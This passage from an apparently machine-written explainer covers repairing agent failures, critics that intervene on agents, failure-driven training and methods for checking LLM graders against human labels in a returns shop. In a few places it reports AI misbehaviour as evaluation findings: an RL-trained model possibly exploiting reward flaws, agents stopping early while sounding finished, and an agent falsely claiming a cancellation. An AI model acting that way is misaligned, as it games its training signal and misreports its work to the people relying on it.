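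The selection loss is the value the agent misses because someone else's trial runs chose the repair:

L = average over failed runs of [R(repair chosen with the agent's own trial runs) − R(repair chosen by the other method)]

Both net gains are for the agent that will use the repair. In the example, the loss is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Liao and Liang estimated the gains from runs they hadn't used to make the choice, so luck in a repair's first few trials couldn't inflate its estimated gain.

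They took the first 60 eligible failures of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld and another 60 in WebShop. They considered several replacement actions at each of three steps per failure. Some came from LLMs, one was random, and one came from a program or rule with access to hidden information, such as where an object was. Each model ran every candidate five times to make its choice. For ALFWorld, the losses are in probability of success, and for WebShop, in reward from 0 to 1:

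| Whose trial runs chose the repair | Loss in ALFWorld | Loss in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger model | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size | 0.07 | 0.08 |

In WebShop, choosing repairs with the agent's own runs gained only 0.16 more than choosing at random, so the losses there look small. But the stronger model lost 45% of that advantage, compared with 36% in ALFWorld.

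More trial runs by the stronger model didn't solve the problem. In ALFWorld, its choices after twenty runs per candidate were worth about as much as choices based on one run per candidate by the agent itself. This was partly because the stronger model often succeeded without a repair, but it still lost 0.17 on failures where it usually needed one too. In 37 cases where the two models had preferred different repairs, each still did better on average with its own choice in fresh runs.

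The stronger model was much better at choosing an action for a given step than at choosing the step. When it picked the best action for each step separately in ALFWorld, its picks had a value of 0.68 for the smaller agent, compared with 0.72 for the agent's own picks.

Selecting repairs for an agent using trial runs from a newer version of it worked even worse, with a loss of 0.55 to 0.60. The newer version had been through one round of fine-tuning on repairs, and it no longer needed a repair at 73% to 82% of the steps where the older version had needed one. If the shop retrains its agent, the staff should check which saved cases still fail before using them again.

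There may be less to gain in customer service. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, choosing with a 2-billion-parameter agent's own trial runs was only 0.10 better than choosing at random, and using a larger model's runs instead reduced that advantage by 0.03. The agent's original action already led to success half the time when it tried again. All the agents in the study had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so these losses may differ in size for much stronger agents.

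### One human reader and the agent's own trial runs

Liao and Liang also had a person choose repairs for the 60 ALFWorld failures. That person saw the full record of each run and the same candidates, but didn't run the agent.

| How they chose the repair | Net gain | Agent runs per failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 | 0 |
| An LLM proposes one repair per step, then the agent tries each five times | 0.27 | 30 |
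| One human reader | 0.34 | 0 |
| The agent tries each candidate once, always taking its most likely output | 0.69 | 21 |
| The agent tries each candidate five times | 0.82 | 107 |

The human did better than random choice but much worse than the agent's own trials. The human also did slightly better than the LLM method, but the difference is too small to tell whether the human was really better.

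This part of the study was exploratory. The only reader was a co-author new to ALFWorld, who marked the information as insufficient in 44 of the 60 cases. The record often doesn't show what is inside closed containers, so even an expert might have had to guess. The average gain was 0.66 on the 27 failures where the reader happened to pick the action suggested by the program that had access to hidden information, and 0.07 on the other 33.

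The trials also benefited from having that action among the candidates. When the agent could choose only among repairs proposed by LLMs, its trials gained 0.64 instead of 0.82. That is still well above the human's score, so the shop would probably do better to have people suggest repairs and then test them with the agent. Even one trial of each repair could help if the staff have good candidates and a safe copy of the shop.

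### Predicting failures without preventing them

Some developers try to rescue runs in progress with a critic, a model that monitors the agent and intervenes when it predicts a failure. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that an accurate critic can make an agent perform much worse.

A small critic trained on 7,636 steps from past runs had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, meaning it gave a randomly chosen failing example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. If the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

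On HotpotQA, the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to about 38%. An agent using GLM-4.7 stayed at 70% with the best version of the intervention and fell to 67% with the worst. On ALFWorld, warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points from a baseline of only 5.8% (p = 0.014).

To explain the difference, Vasudev and colleagues compared runs of the same tasks with and without the critic:

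change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d), where p is the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the critic rescued an estimated 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and ruined an estimated 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, the critic helps only if the agent would fail more than 82% of tasks without it. The agent failed 89%, and the full test confirmed a small benefit. The estimate of d is rough because the agent had few successes for the critic to ruin.

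The returns agent fails only 20% of the time. GLM-4.7 had the best results with interruptions in the study, with r = 25% and d = 15% across HotpotQA and another question-answering benchmark. If the returns agent had the same rates, its success rate would fall from 80% to 73% (0.20 × 0.25 − 0.80 × 0.15 = −0.07).

Better prediction would have helped only a little. If the critic had intervened only in HotpotQA runs that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotpotQA without a critic, 51% when the critic intervened, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but came at random moments.

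In every ruined run, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. In one, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", to a question about Cantonese slang. After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the requested English term.

A new prompt can also make some failing requests succeed and some successful ones fail. An agent that usually succeeds has many more successes to lose than failures to fix, so the staff need to test the prompt on ordinary requests as well as on the kind that led to the change.

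### SENTINEL: turning failures into new tasks

Instead of repairing individual runs, developers can use failures to decide what the agent should practise. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, built a training loop that does this with three parts:

- The Controller, which uses an LLM, reads a sample of recent failures and successes and lists recurring mistakes.
- The Proposer, also an LLM, writes up to ten new tasks aimed at those mistakes. It starts from a sequence of tool calls that works and writes a customer request that requires it, so each task has a known solution.
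- The Solver, the agent in training, practises on the new tasks alongside the original ones. Its next failures go back to the Controller.

If the Solver often picks the wrong version of a product, the Proposer writes requests involving several similar products. As training continued, the Controller found fewer simple omissions and more subtle mistakes, such as not asking the customer for confirmation when the policy required it.

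Wang and colleagues tested the method on τ²-bench's retail tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model. The training and test tasks used the same tools and policies but different customers, orders and products. For comparison, they trained the same model with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of general retail tasks:

| Training | Success rate from the original model | Success rate after fine-tuning on example runs |
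|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| General tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 78.1% |

The share of tasks that the original model solved in all three attempts also rose, from 43.2% to 47.4% with general tasks and to 51.2% with SENTINEL. The general tasks made the fine-tuned model worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have started repeating tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward.

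The comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing failures, because SENTINEL's tasks were both newer and more targeted than the general ones. There are also no published figures on how much the scores vary when training is repeated. A stricter control would give the Proposer randomly chosen runs, without the Controller's list of mistakes, and let it write the same number of new tasks at the same points in training.

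The shop could use this approach for the wrong-item fault, which is common and easy to recreate with similar products. The Controller might never encounter a double refund, so the staff would have to write practice tasks for that fault themselves.

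## Measuring how well an LLM grader agrees with people

The shop's staff compared prompts on held-out requests whose correct outcomes they had worked out beforehand. They can't do that for the 2,000 runs a week that come from real customers, and they have time to read only 300 of those. An LLM grader could read them all, but the staff first need to know how often its verdicts would match their own.

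### Building the reference labels

The shop can get its reference labels, the human verdicts used to test the grader, from the 200 runs its staff draw at random each week. The 100 chosen runs would be unsuitable because a model may have picked them, and a grader built on a similar model would probably recognize the same failures and appear more accurate than it is.

At least two people should read each run separately, without seeing the grader's verdict, which could sway them. They should use the same rubric as the grader and read the same record. If they also looked up later complaints, for example, a disagreement might only mean that the grader had less information. They need to settle the rubric first, because people's criteria drift as they read. They should not test the grader on runs they used to write or adjust its prompt.

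The staff also need a rule for disputes. For example, the two readers could reread the run together and, if they still disagree, let the returns manager decide. They should keep their original verdicts, which show how often two careful people agree. Suppose the first reader marks 42 runs as failures and the second marks 38, with 32 in common. They agree on 184 of the 200 runs, or 92%. After discussing the other 16, they decide that 8 were failures, which makes 40 in total.

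The grader's agreement with each reader should be compared with the 92% agreement between the two readers. If the readers had agreed on only 70% of runs, a grader that matched each of them 70% of the time would agree with them as often as they agreed with each other, and the staff should improve the rubric before concluding that the model is at fault.

### When the human labels are wrong

Experts make mistakes even on questions they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, with answers, from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers checked with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was right in all of these cases. With web access, its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other problems did not specify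 a convention, so the answer key now accepts more than one answer to them.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on older benchmarks. Physicists examined answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 supposed model errors came from a flawed question, a wrong reference answer or bad grading. In one case, the grading program rejected a correct formula because it was written differently from the reference answer.

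The shop's staff should therefore reread the runs where the grader disagrees with their labels and some where it agrees. If they reread only the disagreements, every correction will move the labels towards the grader, and they will never find a run that both they and the grader got wrong. Ansari and colleagues' audit has this weakness on four of its six benchmarks, where the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key.

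### Runs with more than one defensible verdict

Two readers can disagree about a run without either being mistaken. Suppose the returns agent issues the right refund but first asks for a photo of the damage, which the policy neither requires nor forbids. One reader may fail the run for the unnecessary delay, and another may pass it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy.

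It causes trouble when readers have to choose a single verdict. If we ignore slips of attention, the chance that a reader fails a run is

P(reader fails it) = P(only "fail" is defensible) + f × P(either is defensible)

The probabilities are over different readers, and f is how often a reader who could accept either verdict picks "fail". If 30% of readers pick "fail" for a run, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether 30% are sure it failed and the rest are sure it didn't, or whether 60% could accept either verdict and half of those picked "fail".

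People and models can also have different values of f. If the staff tend to pass doubtful runs and the grader tends to fail them, they will disagree on most runs like the one with the photo, even though they see it the same way. A worse grader that also tends to pass doubtful runs could score higher. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that testing graders against forced choices could lead developers to pick one that performed up to 31% worse than the one they would have picked if raters could select every reasonable verdict.

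An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), suggests fixing this in pass/fail grading by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The shop could offer this option to its readers and the grader. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below assumes that every run has a single settled verdict.

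### Scoring the grader on 200 runs

The LLM grader now reads the same 200 runs, with these results:

| | Grader flags the run | Grader passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say it failed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| People say it was good | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Agreement is the share of runs with the same verdict: (30 + 144) / 200 = 87%.
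- Recall is the share of real failures that the grader flags: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags: 16 / 160 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed: 30 / 46 = 65%.

The 87% sounds better than it is. A grader that passed every run without reading it would agree with the staff on all 160 good runs, which is 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement we would expect by luck, p_e:

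κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To get p_e, we assume that the staff and the grader reach their verdicts independently, with the staff failing 20% of runs and the grader failing 23%. Both would then fail a run 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the time and both would pass it 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of the time, so p_e is 0.662. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662) = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two readers' original verdicts have a kappa of 0.75, so the grader agrees with the staff less well than the two readers agree with each other.

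Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of luck. It takes the average failure rate q, here (0.20 + 0.23) / 2 = 0.215, and sets p_e = 2q(1 − q) = 0.338. AC1 is then (0.87 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.80. The same table gives 0.62 or 0.80, depending on the correction.

Neither figure is safe to report alone. The next table compares the grader with one that passes everything. It also shows what would happen if the agent improved until it failed only 5% of the time, while the grader kept the same recall and false-alarm rate:

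| | Shop's grader, 20% of runs fail | Shop's grader, 5% of runs fail | Passes everything, 20% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 87% | 89% | 80% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 65% | 28% | none flagged |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Kappa is 0 for the grader that passes everything, as it should be, while AC1 is 0.76. But kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.36 when the agent improves, even though the grader hasn't changed. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the most useful pair to report, because they don't depend directly on how many runs fail. Precision also matters for planning, but it depends directly on the failure rate. If 5% of runs fail, nearly three in four flagged runs would be false alarms.

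Overall recall doesn't show whether the grader misses the most serious failures. Suppose it catches 30 failures and misses ten. The 30 include all eight date-format failures, which a simple search for the error message could find, but the ten include four of the sample's five wrong-item refunds, the fault that costs the shop the most. The staff should break down the misses by failure type, even though the counts for each type are small.

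### How many failures a test needs

Recall is estimated from only the 40 failures among the 200 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%. The grader could be missing anywhere from one failure in seven to two in five. The false-alarm rate is more certain, at 6% to 16%, because it is estimated from the 160 good runs.

For a margin of about five points either way, the staff would need

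1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 288 failures

At a failure rate of 20%, finding 288 failures takes about 1,440 random runs, or seven weeks of reading. A margin of ten points needs only about 72 failures, which takes two weeks. The staff can pool results from several weeks only if the agent, the rubric and the grader stay the same. A better agent fails less often, so finding enough failures takes longer. At a 5% failure rate, finding 288 would take more than half a year.

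Random runs tell the staff nothing about the grader's recall on double refunds, because the sample contains none.

### The alternative annotator test

The staff may also want to know whether the grader could replace one of them. Comparing both the staff and the grader with the reference labels is unfair to the grader, because the staff's own verdicts helped to create those labels. For example, if the first reader had marked five of the eight disputed failures, that reader would have found 37 of the 40 failures, against the grader's 30.

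Calderon, Reichart and Dror avoid this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) by leaving out one person at a time. They recommend at least three people and say 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The shop could ask a third staff member to read 100 of the random runs.

The first step is to leave out one reader and compare that reader with the grader on every run. Whichever agrees with more of the remaining readers wins the run, and a tie counts in favour of both. With three readers and pass/fail verdicts, the left-out reader wins outright only when all three readers disagree with the grader, and the grader wins outright only when it and the other two readers all disagree with the left-out reader.

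Suppose all three readers contradict the grader on 9 of the 100 runs. The grader then wins or ties on the other 91, whichever reader is left out. If the first reader disagrees with everyone else on 5 runs, the second on 3 and the third on 1, they win or tie on 95, 97 and 99 runs respectively.

The second step is to apply a cost allowance, ε. A grader is much cheaper than a person, so Calderon and colleagues let it do slightly worse. They suggest an allowance of 0.2 if the people are trusted experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The grader beats a reader if its rate is significantly higher than the reader's rate minus the allowance. The test statistic is

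t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the reader's lead over the grader, s is the standard deviation of the run-by-run differences and n is the number of runs. For the first reader, with an allowance of 0.15, t = (0.04 − 0.15) / (0.374 / 10) = −2.94. The table gives the p-values for two allowances:

| Reader left out | Reader wins or ties | Grader wins or ties | Reader's lead | p, allowance 0.15 | p, allowance 0.10 |
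|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 91% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Second | 97% | 91% | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Third | 99% | 91% | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.26 |

The third step corrects for running several tests, since each extra test adds another chance of a lucky result. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient limits. For three tests at the usual 5% level, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. We find the largest p-value that is within its limit, then count that test and every test with a smaller p-value as a win for the grader.

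The last step is to compute the winning rate, ω, which is the share of readers that the grader beats. The grader passes if ω is at least 0.5. The shop's grader beats all three readers with an allowance of 0.15 but none with an allowance of 0.10, so the staff should choose the allowance before they see the results and explain why they chose it.

### What a pass does and does not license

Passing the test justifies using the grader instead of recruiting another person like those who took part, for the same task and the same kind of runs. It doesn't show that the grader is as accurate as a person, because the allowance lets the grader pass even if it does worse than each reader.

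It also doesn't carry over to other criteria. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but had trouble with those about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. The shop should test its grader separately on whether the refund was correct and on whether the reply was clear.

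The test is easier to pass when the human graders are careless or unqualified, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well those graders agreed with one another. A team with only one expert can instead test whether the LLM grader or a less experienced colleague agrees more with the expert.

More surprisingly, the grader that passes everything can satisfy the test when most runs are good. Suppose that all three readers fail the same 14 of the 100 runs, and each also fails 3 runs that nobody else does. Each reader then leads the grader by only 0.11. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, the p-value is about 0.013 for each reader, so the grader beats all three and passes the test.

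Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' results. On a dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and did far better than the other models on that criterion. But its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The shop should use Calderon and colleagues' version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, and set a minimum recall for the grader.

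Researchers already use the test to justify handing labelling work to an LLM. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used it to compare GPT-5-mini with graduate students before GPT-5-mini labelled groups of a language model's internal states. Relying on a pass is sensible here because GPT-5-mini did the same labelling task as the students.

### Planted faults and paired discrimination

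The staff can measure recall on a rare fault by planting it. They take good runs, add a second refund to each and count how many the grader flags. But *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) found, using a simulated support desk, that this recall can also be badly misleading.

In Mohammadi's set-up, a script handles every request correctly. A program then makes one change to a correct run, such as removing the check that an order is eligible for a refund, and replays the steps so that the tools' responses fit the new version. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, to go with 100 correct ones. Nobody had to label the runs, because the program had introduced each fault itself.

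Four of the six faults do not change the agent's final reply. One grader, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, read only the customer's request and that reply, so it could not detect these faults. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of them, and it would have flagged the same runs without the fault. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, but none of 50 cases where the agent had rightly passed the request to a person because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Its recall on these faults therefore depended on which kinds of request the program had planted them in.

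Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A grader that flags every faulty run and no clean one scores 1. A grader whose verdicts have nothing to do with the fault scores about 0. Here are the results for three graders over all six faults:

| Grader | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
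|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, reads request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B model has the highest recall, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it is useless as a grader. For the grader that reads only the reply, subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall would give 0.28, which still overstates how well it detects faults. Many of the faults were in refunds, which it tended to flag even when they had no fault, so the staff need to compare each faulty run with its own original.

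A grader's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as on what it reads. When the 14B model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 0.69. When it was told to check each step, the score rose to 1.00. But the step-checking grader was poor at checking the reply. One planted fault was an invented promise at the end of the reply. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the grader went through all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

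Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The step-checking grader flagged 44 of 50 runs in which the program had made the agent stop too early. Mohammadi also let a model handle 60 requests itself. A program that checks rules and outcomes found that the model had stopped too early in 13 of them, and the grader flagged only 6 of those 13. Many of the runs the grader missed ended with a reply that sounded like a solution. The study covers only one simulated desk and two small models, so the rates may be quite different for a current model.

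For the returns agent, the staff could take 50 good runs and replay each one in the test copy of the shop with a second refund added. If the grader flagged 45 of the altered runs and 5 of the originals, its paired discrimination would be 0.80. They should vary how the second refund happens, since a grader that flags two identical calls in a row may miss two refunds that are ten steps apart.

### Agreement on runs and agreement on rankings

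Developers often use a grader to find out which of two prompts is better, and for that they don't need every verdict to be right. If a share p of an agent's runs fail, the share that the grader flags is on average

p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

With the shop's grader, this comes to 0.10 + 0.65p. The current prompt fails 20% of the time, so the grader flags 23% of its runs. It would flag about 20% of the runs from a new prompt that fails 15% of the time. The new prompt still looks better, but the gap shrinks from five points to about three, so the staff would need more runs to detect it.

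This works only if the grader has the same recall and false-alarm rate for both prompts. Suppose another prompt makes the agent write long, convincing explanations of its decisions, which cause the grader to miss half of the failures. If 25% of this prompt's runs fail, the grader flags 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20% of them. The prompt looks better than the current one but is worse, even though the grader still agrees with people on 80% of this prompt's runs.

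Uneven grading on PHYBench, one of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited, turned a near tie between three models into a 20-point gap. With the original grading program, GPT-5.6-Sol came last with 26.5%, behind Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 46.5%. After the physicists removed flawed questions and an LLM grader replaced the program, GPT-5.6-Sol came first with 90.2%, and the other two scored 87.6% and 89.9%. The new ranking isn't reliable either, because the gaps are small and the physicists looked for flaws only in questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

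A grader can also get a total nearly right while making many mistakes on single runs. The shop's grader flags 46 runs where people found 40 failures, so its estimated failure rate is 23% instead of 20%. Its 10 misses and 16 false alarms partly cancel out, and the staff can use their own labels to correct the remaining error in the rate. The rate is then good enough for a weekly report, but the grader makes too many mistakes on single runs to decide which customers are owed an apology.

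Comparing the grader's ranking of prompts with people's ranking is a weak test when there are only a few prompts. With three prompts, a random order would match people's one time in six. The staff will learn more by labelling some runs from each prompt and checking whether the grader's recall and false-alarm rate are similar across prompts.

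## Where LLM graders match people

The shop's grader agreed with the staff less well than the shop's two readers agreed with each other, but many published graders do better. LLM graders became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons between two chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure leaves out ties and comes from short conversations, so it is weak evidence about graders that read long agent runs.

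Later studies cover a wider range of work. Agreement is usually highest when the grader can compare the work with a correct answer or a list of specific requirements, and lower when it has to judge overall quality.

### Short answers with a reference answer

The simplest job for an LLM grader is to decide whether a short answer means the same as a reference answer. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They checked it on 400 answers to maths, factual and reading questions, which two people also graded without seeing the model's verdicts.

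*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a similar check on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Two people graded about 100 randomly drawn answers, and about 120 in all. These are the values of Cohen's kappa from both studies:

| Answers | Grader and first person | Grader and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
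| Five benchmarks (400) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA only (80 of the 400) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| LongMemEval, random sample (about 100) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LongMemEval, all graded answers (about 120) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

In every row, the grader agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. It also showed no sign of favouring its own answers. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written half of the 400 answers and GPT-4o the other half, and the grader agreed with people almost equally well on both halves.

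On HotpotQA, the two people disagreed about 6 of the 80 answers. The grader disagreed with the first person about one answer and with the second about seven. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the reference answers were ambiguous. If so, the grader and the first person may have read them the same way, which doesn't make the second person wrong.

The kappa of 0.97 is also higher than it would be in normal use, because Chauhan and colleagues selected equal numbers of answers that the grader had marked right and wrong. The grader and the first person disagreed on only one HotpotQA answer. If that was a wrong answer that the grader had passed, the grader caught 40 of the 41 wrong answers in the sample. But it normally passes 93% of these models' HotpotQA answers. If one in 40 of those is wrong, it misses errors in 2.3% of all answers and catches them in 7%, so its recall is only about 75%, and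 kappa would fall to about 0.85. The LongMemEval sample was random, which avoids this problem and may partly explain its lower kappas.

A reference answer can also help a grader give partial credit. In *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), people and models solved written detective cases and answered questions in their own words. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 3, using a reference answer and a rubric it had written from examples. It gave exactly the same score as a human marker 87.4% of the time, while the five human markers matched each other 88.6% of the time.

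The researchers wrote the test answers themselves, so real answers might be harder to grade. They also chose this prompt because it scored highest of five on the same test, but the other four scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so the choice made little difference.

### Agent runs with specific criteria

An agent can often complete a task in several acceptable ways, so a single reference answer is less useful. Developers can instead list what a successful run must include. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) wrote sub-goals such as "Agent should enable Wifi" and asked GPT-4.1 whether each run had achieved them. The model judged each sub-goal several times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

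They compared these verdicts with human labels on airline tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. Cohen's kappa depended on which model the agent ran on:

| Agent's model | τ²-bench airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Each figure comes from only 27 to 42 sub-goals in nine or ten runs, so a single verdict can change it a lot. For example, if an agent failed 4 of 40 sub-goals and the grader caught three of those failures with one false alarm, kappa would be 0.72. If the grader caught only two, again with one false alarm, kappa would be 0.53. The grader did worst on runs by an agent that used the same model as the grader, but with so few sub-goals this could easily be chance.

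The human labellers could also mark a sub-goal as ambiguous, and Chong and colleagues counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the grader, which can only raise kappa. They don't report agreement between human labellers, so we can't tell whether a kappa of 0.60 is poor or about as good as a second person would do.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone for a user whose requests leave out details. For example, if the user asks for a table at their usual restaurant, the agent has to find the restaurant in their past bookings but ask them what time they want. Claude Sonnet 5 grades each run on about five criteria, such as whether the agent booked the right restaurant.

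On 100 runs, the grader agreed with human labellers on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and on whether the run succeeded in 97% of runs (kappa 0.94). A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong verdict can change its result. With five criteria per run and independent mistakes, about one run in five would contain a wrong verdict. One likely reason that agreement on whole runs was still high is that most runs on this benchmark fail, often on several criteria, and one wrong verdict doesn't change the result of a run that fails on something else.

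Ning and colleagues had two human labellers, but each labelled a different half of the runs, so this study has no figure for agreement between humans either. They also tried a second LLM grader, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with Claude on 95.9% of the criteria. The results therefore don't depend much on which of these models is the grader, although both could be making the same mistakes.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader for more subjective judgements. Claude Opus 4.8 scores every step of a run from 0 to 1 on whether it serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and checks its results. A rubric for each task describes the behaviour that earns each score. For example, when a task involves reconciling three files of sales records, an agent that reads all three at once scores at least 0.8 for efficiency on that step, while one that reads the same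 file twice scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Three experts scored 50 steps from 25 tasks, after practising together on five others. The grader agreed with the experts' average scores (kappa 0.85) almost as closely as the experts agreed with one another (0.87). This comparison slightly favours the grader, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks, while the experts were compared on their individual scores. The grader's agreement was highest on whether a step served the goal (0.87) and lowest on whether the agent checked its results (0.83), where experts have to decide how much checking is enough.

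Other models gave somewhat different scores with the same rubrics. When Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same runs, the correlation between two models' scores for a task averaged 0.81. A developer who switches grading models should therefore test the new one, even if the rubric stays the same.

In all three studies, the researchers tested their own graders on small samples. Researchers usually improve a grader that does badly before they publish, so these figures probably show what a carefully prepared grader can do on familiar tasks. A team's first grading prompt, written in an afternoon, will probably match human graders less well.

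### Expert work

Professional work is harder to grade because quality depends partly on judgment and taste. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared finished work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, without being told who or what had made it. A comparison took over an hour on average, so the researchers also trained a model to make the same comparisons.

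*MKA* (2026) uses professional tasks too, but its raters decide whether a piece of work meets each of a list of criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people and an LLM grader gave partial-credit scores to answers about business cases. The three studies measured agreement in different ways:

| Study | What counts as agreement | Grader and people | People with each other |
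|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same choice between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict on one criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |

The GDPval experts agree with each other on 71% of comparisons, and the grader's rate of agreement with them is within five points of that. A grader can therefore do nearly as well as a person and still be a poor guide to which of two reports is better. Both agreement rates are well below the 80% from 2023, although the two studies may have treated ties differently. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider their grader a full substitute.

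The grader in *MKA* has a kappa of 0.91, one of the best results on professional work, but it still disagreed with a person about 19 times as often as two people disagreed with each other (3.8% of verdicts versus 0.2%). Some of its false alarms came from requiring exact wording where experts accepted an equivalent. Others came from reading the code of an interactive product without running it. A developer could reduce both kinds of error by listing acceptable alternatives and letting the grader run the product.

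The difference between 71% and 99.8% suggests that people agree much more on specific criteria than on overall quality. But experts can disagree about what the criteria should be. When people in the business study wrote their own rubrics for the same questions, the rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and any two typically differed by 3.6 items. A grader could apply one of these rubrics perfectly and still overlook something another expert considers essential.

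The business study also suggests that seeing a grader's verdict can sway people. The grader's scores were 6.4 points higher than people's on average, and their rank correlation with people's scores was only 0.54, where 1 would mean both ranked the work in the same order. Yet when people reviewed the automated grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable.

### Conditions for good agreement

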